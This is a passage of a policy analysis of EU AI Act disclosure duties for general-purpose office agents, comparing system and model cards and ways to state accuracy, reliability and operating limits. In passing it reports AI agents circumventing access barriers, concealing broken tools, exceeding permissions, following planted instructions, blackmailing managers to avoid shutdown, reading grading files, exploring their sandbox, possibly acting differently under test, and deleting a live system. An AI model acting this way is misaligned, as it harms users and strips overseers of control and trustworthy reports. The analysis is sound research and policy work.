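OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing much closer to the work of an office agent. OpenAI tested the model in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales, and counted how often it caused harm nobody had asked for, such as sending unauthorised messages, making unauthorised payments and leaking data.

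OpenAI also gives the agent a *confirmation policy*, a set of instructions on when it must stop and get the user's approval, for example before certain messages or purchases. With this policy, which users get by default, GPT-6 Astra produced a harmful outcome in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Unauthorised messages occurred in 1.4% of cases and unauthorised transactions in 4.3%. Without the policy, the overall rates were 3.4% for Astra and 18.8% for Sol, so the policy made a much larger difference to the older model.

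For the finance team whose agent wrote to a supplier on Monday, the most useful of these facts is that the policy exists. The percentages are harder to apply. OpenAI made the tests deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, so the firm cannot assume it will see three mishaps in every hundred invoices. Its rate could be far lower, or it could be higher if its folders are even messier than those in the test.

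Other tests in the card concern conduct that matters in almost any job:

- When the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the product's other safeguards. In an office, the barrier might be a locked personnel folder.
- When a task needed a web search and the search tool was broken, the model failed to mention this in 1.6% of runs at its highest effort setting. The older model failed to mention it in 77.8%. An agent that checks applicants' former employers online should admit when it couldn't.
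- In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who planted instructions in material that the model read succeeded at least once in 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure was 27.0%.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and are "built to handle everything". That phrase is the closest the appendix comes to stating an intended purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, such a broad description would make the product high-risk unless there were consistent exclusions elsewhere.

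An agent with no fixed use is hard to describe because its tasks and permissions change, and one test in the appendix measures whether it stays within its limits when they do. OpenAI gave a dot a first task, then five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, all in the same workspace. Its permissions often changed along the way without anyone telling it, so it had to infer them from business records and earlier decisions. It overstepped them in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI classed these breaches as moderate and found no severe ones. Its examples were an edit to a shared document and information carried from one task to an unrelated one.

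OpenAI believes a reasonable user might not strongly object to such lapses, but that depends on the job. If the agent sees an employee's sick note while handling expenses and remembers it when ranking internal candidates, that employee has good reason to object. The result also suggests that the firm could keep recruitment and bookkeeping in separate workspaces as a precaution, although OpenAI did not test whether that would help.

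Finding these results takes persistence. A deployer first has to work out which model its agent runs on. By late November, OpenAI's index page, *Deployment safety*, listed the Astra card, an addendum to it for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and separate updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Astra card's change log has six entries for September alone, including a correction to health scores that OpenAI had calculated with a faulty configuration.

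### Google: short cards that refer to older cards

Google's model cards are brief and have a heading for intended usage. Under that heading, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card lists "agentic workflows, coding tasks, and multi-week enterprise processes", the same wording as in the previous version's card. The last category includes both recruitment rounds and annual audits. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the model of that name as one for coding, "enterprise knowledge work" and cyber defence, which is no narrower.

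The entries on limitations have a different weakness, which is that they can rely on older cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card, from September 2026, mentions hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact), occasional slowness, and uneven knowledge of recent events. For more, it refers the reader to the card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which refers to the one for 3.6 Flash, and so on through the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* and the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Two of the cards in between contain no limitations of their own, and the last card describes a larger model from ten months earlier. A reader who follows every reference opens six documents, while the practitioners interviewed in 2022 had trouble combining two.

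The entries on acceptable use follow the same chain of references, although the employee with 60 CVs would most want to find this information quickly. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* is better because it refers directly to the company's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy.

That card's limitations are also more informative, because Omni Flash has the narrower task of making videos. Google warns that the model has trouble with complex motion, accurate on-screen text and keeping a scene consistent through several edits. A film-maker can plan around these problems much more easily than an accountant can plan around a warning about "hallucinations".

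Technical facts are useful to deployers whatever they use the model for. On its page for Gemma 4, an open model from Google, NVIDIA advises users to put images before text and says video can last up to 60 seconds. It also explains which of five image settings suits each kind of material, with the higher ones better for reading documents and small print. Someone setting up an agent to read scanned invoices could apply this advice directly.

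### Article 13(3), item by item

The table compares these documents with the minimum contents of instructions for use, as the European Commission publishes them. It assumes that one company makes both the model and the agent, since otherwise the documents would not identify the agent's provider. The column for the EU documentation form covers only what downstream providers receive. The marks are judgements about what each kind of document usually offers a firm that deploys an agent, and a particular card may offer more.

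| Item in Article 13(3) | EU documentation form | Typical model card | Current system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Provider's identity and contact details | Partly answered | Partly answered | Partly answered |
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Partly answered: broad categories, or prohibitions only | Partly answered: a few kinds of work | Partly answered: "general use", minus blocked areas |
| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Absent | Partly answered: benchmark scores | Partly answered: strong on resistance to attack |
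| (b)(iii) Circumstances that create risks | Absent | Partly answered: general limitations | Partly answered: strong on severe misuse |
| (b)(iv) Features that help to explain output | Absent | Absent | Partly answered: how far the model's written reasoning reveals its behaviour |
| (b)(v) Performance for particular groups | Absent | Absent | Partly answered: some fairness tests, and tests for teenage users |
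| (b)(vi) Input data, or facts about training data | Answered | Answered | Partly answered |
| (b)(vii) Help with interpreting output | Absent | Partly answered: date limits of the model's knowledge | Partly answered: rates of error and of false reports |
| (c) Changes planned in advance | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| (d) Human oversight measures | Absent | Absent | Partly answered: when the agent asks for approval |
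| (e) Resources, lifetime, maintenance | Partly answered: infrastructure needed | Absent | Absent |
| (f) How to collect and read logs | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The system card touches on nine of the twelve items and fully answers none. The form leaves eight blank, which is understandable because it is meant for programmers who connect a model to a product. Its only full answers concern input data, and even these are technical. From them the firm can learn which files the model accepts, but not whether a CV and a web search are a fair basis for ranking anyone.

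Most of the system card's partial answers concern behavior that OpenAI can measure without knowing the customer's line of work, such as whether a model exceeds its permissions, obeys a malicious email or conceals a broken tool. These results remain relevant when the deployer gives the agent a different task. OpenAI cannot measure in the same way how well the agent does a particular job, such as ranking bookkeepers. A deployer can therefore learn a fair amount about how an agent might misbehave, but very little about how well it will do the work.

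The entry on groups of people has moved furthest from the original idea. For Mitchell and colleagues, results by age, gender and skin type were central to a model card. Staufer and colleagues report that the system card for ChatGPT Agent included fairness tests, and the Astra card reports how the model treats users under 18. But Article 13 concerns the people on whom a deployer uses the system, who in recruitment are the applicants and never type anything to the agent.

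A provider could fill two gaps in the cards without knowing anything about its customers' work, so the lack of a fixed use does not explain them. The cards omit logs because they mainly describe models, and logs are part of the product. They omit planned changes because companies record changes after making them.

### Does it matter that nobody wrote these cards for deployers?

Developers can object that this comparison judges system cards by a standard they were not written to meet. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6* system card as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce safety risks before deployment. The card's natural readers are researchers, journalists, regulators and competitors who want to check whether the company should have released the model. Unlike a finance team, they need long tables, failed tests and descriptions of method.

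It would be a mistake to ask companies to rewrite their system cards as instructions for use, because they might well cut the passages that outsiders most need to see. A customer manual would probably not have included OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misconduct, which makes the model harder to monitor. Public scrutiny also works quickly, as the Hacker News reader showed with Anthropic's hidden safeguard.

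The defence works less well for model cards. Google DeepMind says it hopes the information in the Gemini 3 Pro card, including on intended uses, will help developers build responsible products on the model. By that standard, three kinds of work and a trail of six documents are a poor result. The defence is also incomplete for system cards in California, where a developer may use one to meet its legal duty to publish a model's intended uses. A card used this way covers use as well as risk.

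A larger problem is that the defence assumes a deployer can find the practical information elsewhere. Some of it is in help pages and administrators' guides. For example, Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. But 26 of the 30 had no system card of their own, and most had no published safety test of the agent as people actually use it. A firm that bought such an agent cannot find the missing results in the manual, because nobody has published them.

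For the best-documented agents, the remedy would take fairly little work. OpenAI has already written down when its agents ask for approval, how often they ignore a warning, and what happens when they do a dozen tasks in a row. The company could put these facts on two pages for the people who assign the tasks, with a link to the full card for the evidence.

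## Can performance be stated for tasks that nobody has listed?

A two-page guide of that kind would still lack a figure for how well the agent does the customer's work, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Under Article 13(3)(b)(ii), this is the level that the provider has tested and validated and that "can be expected", and the instructions must also give any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it.

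Expected accuracy is a prediction about jobs the system has not done yet. The provider of a CV-screening tool can make that prediction fairly easily, because next month's CVs will look much like those in its tests. But if the provider of the office agent sets no limits on its use, the agent is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, and the provider has to declare an expected accuracy for Monday's invoices, Thursday's applicants and whatever somebody asks for next week.

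### Accuracy without a right answer

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure for many agent tasks because it requires a standard for judging outputs right or wrong. Developers can test an image classifier on pictures that people have labelled, but an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, equity and local policy, and no single allocation is clearly correct. The Act's requirement for consistent performance adds little. The Act does not define consistency, and testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it has the same weaknesses as those measures.

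Some of the office agent's tasks have one correct answer and others don't. An invoice either matches a purchase order or doesn't, but two experienced recruiters can rank the same 60 applicants differently without either making a mistake.

Still, Article 15(3) does not prescribe a metric, and a provider that knows the job can usually find something to measure. The provider of a recruitment agent could report how often the agent overlooks a qualification that the vacancy requires, or how far its top ten candidates overlap with a panel's. An agent could score well on overlap by copying the panel's prejudices, but an employer could use both figures if the provider labelled them honestly. A provider cannot choose a metric for a job it does not know about, and this is a more serious problem for a general agent than the lack of a single right answer.

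In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) ask the standards committee to settle how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks.

Accuracy also measures only the result. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad business goal and access to a simulated company's emails. The agent read that managers planned to shut it down. It then threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A score for progress towards the goal would not have recorded the threat.

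Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most suitable of the Act's measures because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions and needs no fixed answer. They object that Article 15(4) treats it mainly as resilience to technical faults, to be addressed with backups and fail-safe plans. Backups do not help when an agent slowly drifts from its goal. However, the paragraph says only that robustness "may be achieved" by such means, and it expressly covers errors from interaction with people or other systems. A standard could therefore require more without any change to the law.

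### Two trials with a vending machine

An agent's success can be hard to predict even when it is easy to define. In 2025 Anthropic told Claude to run a small vending operation in its office, stock what employees wanted and make a profit. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude found suppliers of speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to demand. But it once offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss.

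Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models and a second agent as "CEO". Results improved substantially in its own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at the newspaper at more than $1,000, though the headline of the newspaper article they cite gives the figure as hundreds.

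Researchers call such uneven competence "jaggedness", meaning that an agent can match people at one task and fail badly at another that looks no harder. The second trial shows that performance can also be uneven within a single task, since the software and the job stayed the same and only the office and the people in it changed. If Anthropic had declared the results from its own offices as the expected level of performance, the accurate figure would still have misled the newspaper.

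Employees had already talked Claude into discounts in the first trial, so by the second Anthropic could have warned that results would depend on how hard customers tried to exploit the agent. It could have done so even if, as Gardhouse and colleagues say, the researchers could not have anticipated the particular methods that customers used to derail Claude. Under Article 13, providers must state foreseeable circumstances such as these attempts, and they can do so even when they cannot quantify the effect.

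### How far a test result reaches

Suppose a provider nevertheless declares that its agent completes 99% of steps correctly. If a job has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all succeed is *pⁿ*. The table shows the results.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

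Reconciling a month's invoices can take 100 steps, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish the job without an error only about one time in three.

In practice, an agent's steps are seldom independent. An agent that notices a failed search can run it again, which improves the odds. But an agent that misreads a supplier's name at the start may get everything after that wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this compounding of errors among the features that set agents apart from other models. The 37% is therefore not a forecast for any particular agent, but it does mean that a provider has to say whether its figure refers to a step or to a finished job.

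The number of tests also limits what a provider can claim. If an agent's true failure rate is *f*, it passes all of *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 300 tests, this probability falls to 5% when *f* is about 1%. If the agent passes all 300, the provider can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure raises this upper bound to about 1.6%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the provider would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

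This calculation holds only for tasks drawn at random from the same pool as the tests. If 290 of the 300 tests were invoices and ten were rankings of job applicants, the 1% limit would apply to that mixture. For rankings alone, ten successes in ten tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. For a kind of task missing from the pool, such as drafting a lease, the tests set no limit.

The choice of tasks for the pool can even change which agent looks better. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 review, notes that the ranking of agents varies with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge used to score the results.

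A provider can estimate an agent's performance on a task outside the pool only by assuming that the task resembles the tested ones in some way. Researchers have tried assuming that longer tasks are harder, that different tasks require the same abilities, and that some of an agent's behavior stays the same from task to task.

### Time horizons

A *time horizon* describes an agent by the length of the tasks it can manage. The length is the time a skilled person needs, and has nothing to do with how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which this nonprofit evaluator developed. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task. Then, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, a logistic curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of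 the human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

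A provider could use such a result to write, "This agent succeeds about half the time on self-contained software tasks that a computer can grade and that would take a skilled newcomer a week." That sentence covers many tasks that nobody has listed, but an employer could easily misread it.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even if it succeeds at about half of them overall. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a customer's jobs were all like those in the failing third, the model would fail at them despite its average.

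A task shorter than the horizon is not necessarily safe to hand over. With a horizon of 40 hours and an illustrative β of 1, the formula gives 80% success at 10 hours and 99% only at about 24 minutes. A provider should not publish the 99% figure, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its upper end separately. In a January note on how people misread its results, METR (2026) estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with an error rate in the tasks themselves well below 1%. This is the same number as in the clean-record calculation, but it applies to each band separately.

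Task length also depends on whether a job divides into separate parts. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that rule, reconciling 300 unrelated invoices is a task of a few minutes repeated 300 times. An agent that could work on one difficult program for a week might still get three of the invoices wrong.

The horizon is least reliable for work unlike the tasks METR measured, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model operates a computer by viewing the screen. If that ratio still held, a 40-hour horizon would fall to between 24 minutes and an hour for an agent that clicks through an accounting program. Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,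 re-estimated the curve from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Matching one invoice or reading one CV would take a person about 2 minutes or less.

Judgement is a further gap. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relates, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

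The figures are imprecise even for software. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Time horizons are therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what one product will do, which is what Article 13 concerns.

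### Ability profiles

An *ability profile* replaces the single measure of length with several kinds of difficulty. The underlying idea comes from educational testing, where examiners use item response theory to estimate from past answers how a pupil will do on a new question. In its simplest form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the person or model, *b* is the difficulty of the task on the same scale, and *a* is how sharply the two separate success from failure. With an ability of 4 and *a* set at 2, the formula predicts 88% success on a task of difficulty 3 and 12% on one of difficulty 5. Fithian used this kind of model to re-estimate the time horizons.

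*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to many abilities at once. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics that rate how much a question demands of, for instance, logical reasoning, specialist knowledge or understanding what other people think. A language model applied the rubrics to questions from 63 benchmark tasks. The researchers used the answers of 15 models to work out what level of each demand a model could handle, and then predicted whether it would get a new question right. Their predictions beat those of standard methods, most clearly on tasks and benchmarks they had held back.

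The office agent's provider could publish the profile, and the firm could use software to rate a job before assigning it. The software would rate a request to rank bookkeepers on each demand, and the firm would see a predicted chance of success even though the provider had never thought of recruitment. Of the approaches discussed here, this comes closest to stating an accuracy that "can be expected" for an unlisted task.

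The method has not yet been shown to work for such tasks. Its rubrics rate questions that have right answers, so the difficulty Gardhouse and colleagues raise about accuracy applies here too. Benchmark questions also differ from an afternoon's work with a mailbox and a spreadsheet. Predictions become doubtful when a job is more demanding than any of the test questions, or makes demands that no rubric covers. A profile might have shown in advance that Claude was poor at judging the motives of employees who asked for discounts, but only if somebody had included a scale for it. Treating applicants fairly does not get easier or harder with the level of the task, so the entry on particular groups of people would remain empty.

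Current published profiles are much coarser. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a general index and into separate scores for some fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 and Fable scores 167. A firm that chose a model for programming by the overall score would therefore pick the weaker one. Neither mathematics nor software engineering is close to bookkeeping or recruitment.

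### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Some properties of an agent concern how it works whatever the task, such as whether it gives the same result twice, whether it performs as well when a request is reworded, and whether it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of this sort, each on a scale from 0 to 1, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. The table gives one measure from each of the paper's four groups, with invented examples.

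| Property | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed | Five successes in five runs give 1, four in five give 0.36 |
| Robustness to rewording | Accuracy with reworded requests divided by accuracy with the originals, at most 1 | A fall from 80% to 72% gives 0.9 |
| Predictability | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success, 0 for failure | A failure at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum that is averaged |
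| Safety | 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity | Violations in 4% of tasks, at severity 0.25, give 0.99 |

An agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1 for consistency. This is deliberate, because it is much easier for a firm to plan around a job the agent never manages than one it manages on four days out of five.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times under identical conditions, then repeated the tests with five rewordings of each request, with broken tools, and with changed data formats.

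Over two years, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with faulty tools and altered formats but varied a good deal in how they handled a reworded request. The examples in Article 15(4), backups and fail-safe plans for technical faults, address the kind of robustness where agents already do fairly well. An office may have more trouble when two employees phrase the same request differently.

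On predictability, recent models have become better *calibrated*, meaning that their reported confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. But on GAIA, they have not become noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence for every invoice and matches 80% of them correctly is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the finance team decide which invoices to check.

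With such results, a provider could tell customers how often repeated runs agree, how much accuracy the agent loses when people reword a request, and whether its confidence is reliable enough to act on. The provider could give this information without listing the agent's uses, and a firm could use it to decide how closely to supervise a new job at the start.

Reliability measurements still come from particular tasks. Consistency measured in customer service may not hold in recruitment, and reliability improved at different rates on the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used. They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, that they used one software set-up for each, and that a language model judged the safety violations. Their formulas also require someone to decide whether a run succeeded. When recruiters disagree about the right ranking of CVs, consistency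 of outcome is therefore no easier to measure than accuracy. For tasks like this, a provider could instead have the agent rank the same CVs twice and measure how similar the rankings are, which doesn't require a right answer.

Safety needs separate treatment. A 1% rate of the most severe violations gives the same score of 0.99 as the minor violations in the table, though a firm would hardly regard them as equal. Gardhouse and Oueslati mention Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. In a success rate, that would count as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average for this reason. A provider should likewise describe the worst thing that happened in its tests as well as how often something went wrong.

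### Guessing as a property of the model

Whether a model guesses when it lacks the answer has a clear meaning in almost any job. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that it answered wrongly rather than declined to answer, and calls this the hallucination rate.

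Models differ widely on this measure, and some have rates above 50%.

Suppose two agents have to answer 100 factual questions about applicants' former employers, and each can answer 60 correctly. If one answers 60% of the other 40 falsely, it gives 24 false answers. If the other has a rate of 5%, it gives two and leaves 38 questions for a person to look up. One of Thursday's applicants could lose an interview over a false statement about a former employer, so this difference may matter more to the firm than a few points of general capability.

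A provider could state the rate for all uses in one line, but it should give the share of correct answers next to it, because a useless model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The line should also give the effort setting, since the rate may vary with it. The test measures factual knowledge, so the rate may not reflect how an agent performs in use. An agent that declines to answer a question about a date may still make up a total when a scanned invoice is illegible, and an agent with web access may find facts that its model can't supply.

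### Agents that recognise a test

All these figures hold only if an agent behaves in use as it did in testing. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and act differently otherwise. If that is common, a provider could run thousands of honest tests and still declare a level of performance that customers should not expect.

The study they cite, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), supports only part of this. In it, models had to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. A model must be able to recognise a test to behave differently in one, but the study did not measure whether models did behave differently. Newer models may well be better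 at recognising tests.

The objection probably applies more to figures on conduct than to figures on skill. A model that detects signs of a test might put in more effort or check its work more often, but it has no obvious way to match invoices better than it is able to. It could more easily improve its conduct just for the test. Figures on whether an agent respects its permissions or reports that a tool was broken are therefore more open to the objection, and these are also the figures that carry over best from one job to another.

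One answer is to correct the figures with evidence from real use. Article 72 of the Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after the sale, and deployers must monitor the system and keep logs. If a provider has declared a failure rate of 1% and then checks 300 randomly chosen customer jobs, it should find about three failures. If the true rate were 1%, fewer than one in 200 such checks would find nine or more. A provider that found nine would have good reason to revise its instructions, whether the cause was an agent that recognised its tests or tests that were too easy.

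Field data also partly solve the problem of unlisted tasks. A provider with thousands of customers will soon see which jobs they assign, and can test the agent on those. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time anyway, because the databases, tools and data formats around an agent change. But when an agent's underlying model changes, as often happens, data collection largely has to start again.

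The correction works only where somebody can recognise a failure. A firm finds out about an unmatched invoice when the supplier complains, but it may never find out that the agent ranked job applicants badly. It learns how the bookkeeper it hired turned out, but not how the other 59 applicants would have done, and an applicant whom the agent wrongly placed at the bottom has no reason to suspect an error. For such jobs the provider would need to arrange a separate check, such as having recruiters read a random sample of the rejected files without seeing the agent's ranking. This would show how often the recruiters disagree with the agent, but not how often the agent is wrong.

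## What can be disclosed when the uses cannot be listed?

A provider that cannot list its agent's uses in advance, or give an accuracy figure for next month's jobs, still knows which tools the agent has. It can also limit what the agent may read and spend, have the software show its steps to the user, and count afterwards what customers used the agent for.

### An inventory of actions

Nannini and colleagues propose that an agent's provider begin with an *action inventory*, a list of what the agent can do, including its tools, permissions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. They argue that an agent's legal duties follow from its outside effects rather than its internal design. The provider checks whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a product such as a smart meter, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector such as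 health care. Each "yes" may mean that another EU law applies.

The proposal is meant for the provider's own compliance work, but a deployer could use the same list. For the office agent it might look like this:

| Tool | What the agent can do | Data within reach | People it can affect | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Search, read and send messages | Every mailbox it can open, with attachments | Staff, suppliers, applicants, anyone with an email address | No, once a message has reached an outsider |
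| Shared files | Open, create, change and delete documents | Invoices, orders, contracts, and CVs if someone saves them there | Anyone named in a document | Usually, if the firm keeps old versions |
| Spreadsheet | Enter, sort and calculate | Whatever the agent copies in | Anyone whose bill, pay or application depends on the figures | Yes, until someone acts on the figures |
| Web browser | Open pages, fill in forms, press buttons | The public web, and any site where the firm is logged in | No limit that the provider can state | Depends on the site |

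This half page covers Monday's invoices and Thursday's applicants equally well. A finance manager can see from it that emails to outsiders need the most care and that an agent that only matches invoices does not need to delete files.

The entries are reliable only if something outside the model enforces them. Nannini and colleagues point out that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may delete them anyway. A provider that wants to write "cannot delete files" has to leave the delete function out of the agent's connection to the folder.

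A list of what the provider *expects* the agent to do with its tools would be much weaker. In *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents software for analysing recorded agent runs, two assessors looked for activity unrelated to the task. In five tasks, the agent had explored the system it was running on, for example the directories around its workspace. In six, all with the same model, it had read the test files used to grade its work. Some agents had also contacted online services irrelevant to the job.

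The inventory has a more serious gap for the office agent, which can rank 60 applicants by opening files and filling in a spreadsheet, just as it does for invoices. No row covers ranking, because ranking has no outside effect until somebody acts on it. The question about regulated sectors doesn't reveal this use either, because a spreadsheet belongs to no sector. The column on people hints at it only if whoever filled it in thought of CVs.

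### How a browser or a code tool opens the list

The browser row gives very little information about what the agent can do. Through a browser, the agent could order stationery, accept a supplier's terms, post on the firm's social media account or log in to a recruitment site. The provider cannot list all these actions because they depend on what websites offer and where the firm has accounts. A tool that lets the agent write and run code allows an even wider range of actions, since a short program can do things for which the agent has no dedicated tool.

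The ways an agent can combine its tools add to the difficulty. Nannini and colleagues note that *k* tools over *n* steps allow up to *kⁿ* different paths, so the office agent's four tools allow up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, over ten steps. Most of these paths would be pointless and don't need to be in an inventory. But a provider that has listed every tool has still tested only a tiny part of what the agent can do with them.

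Marking which tools are open-ended would make the list more useful. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that connect agents to other software, distinguishes tools that reach constrained environments from those that reach general ones. It describes earlier evidence on this point as scarce. A firm that saw a browser marked as open-ended could switch it off for any job that doesn't need it.

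Some agents also find and connect to new tools while they work, so the inventory no longer matches the product the customer has. Nannini and colleagues observe that the provider cannot have the written agreement required by Article 25(4) with a supplier that the agent discovers during a job. Most operators of such tools fall outside the Act's categories.

### Changes that nobody can trace

An agent's behaviour can also change while its tools stay the same. Nannini and colleagues treat choosing among documented tools as normal behaviour if the provider foresaw and tested it, but say that retraining on customers' data may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is *drift*, in which nobody changes the product but the agent finds new ways to combine its tools, accumulates memories that affect later jobs, or develops ways around supervision.

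They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its drift cannot be traced. A provider has to show that its system stays within the limits the provider assessed. A provider that cannot detect when the agent leaves those limits cannot show that human oversight works, that the agent remains accurate and robust, or that its logs and post-sale monitoring are adequate.

The conclusion Nannini and colleagues reach applies to high-risk agents whose drift is untraceable, so it does not make every high-risk agent unlawful. They cite research that measured drift in systems of several agents, though the drift was irregular and current monitoring would probably miss it. They also write that a provider can sell an agent before solving such problems, as long as it has addressed them to the degree the Act requires, which is a less strict standard than their conclusion suggests.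 They presented the conclusion as current law in April 2026, but since the July amendment it cannot affect an agent for recruitment until December 2027.

Their remedy is for the provider to save dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the behaviour it assessed, and reassess the agent when the difference exceeds a set threshold. Deployers would benefit if the provider shared some of this information. If the inventory had a date and version number, for example, the firm could check on Thursday whether the agent still has the same tools as on Monday.

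### Operating conditions

Makers of automated vehicles have a similar problem, because they don't know where a buyer will drive or why. They declare an *operational design domain*, which SAE International's standard J3016 defines as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The first version of UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, limited such systems to 60 km/h and to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. These limits applied regardless of the purpose of the trip.

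The provider of the office agent could set conditions of the same kind. The entries below are invented.

| Condition | What the provider could declare | How far software can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Works only in folders that the firm has released to it, and never with health records | Well for folders, less well for the kind of content in them |
| Spending | Up to €200 per order and €1,000 a month | Well, through the payment account |
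| Reversibility | Asks before any step that nobody can undo | Well for known steps such as sending an email, poorly for buttons on unfamiliar websites |
| Supervision | Works unattended only on internal documents | Partly: software can record a click but not whether the person read anything |

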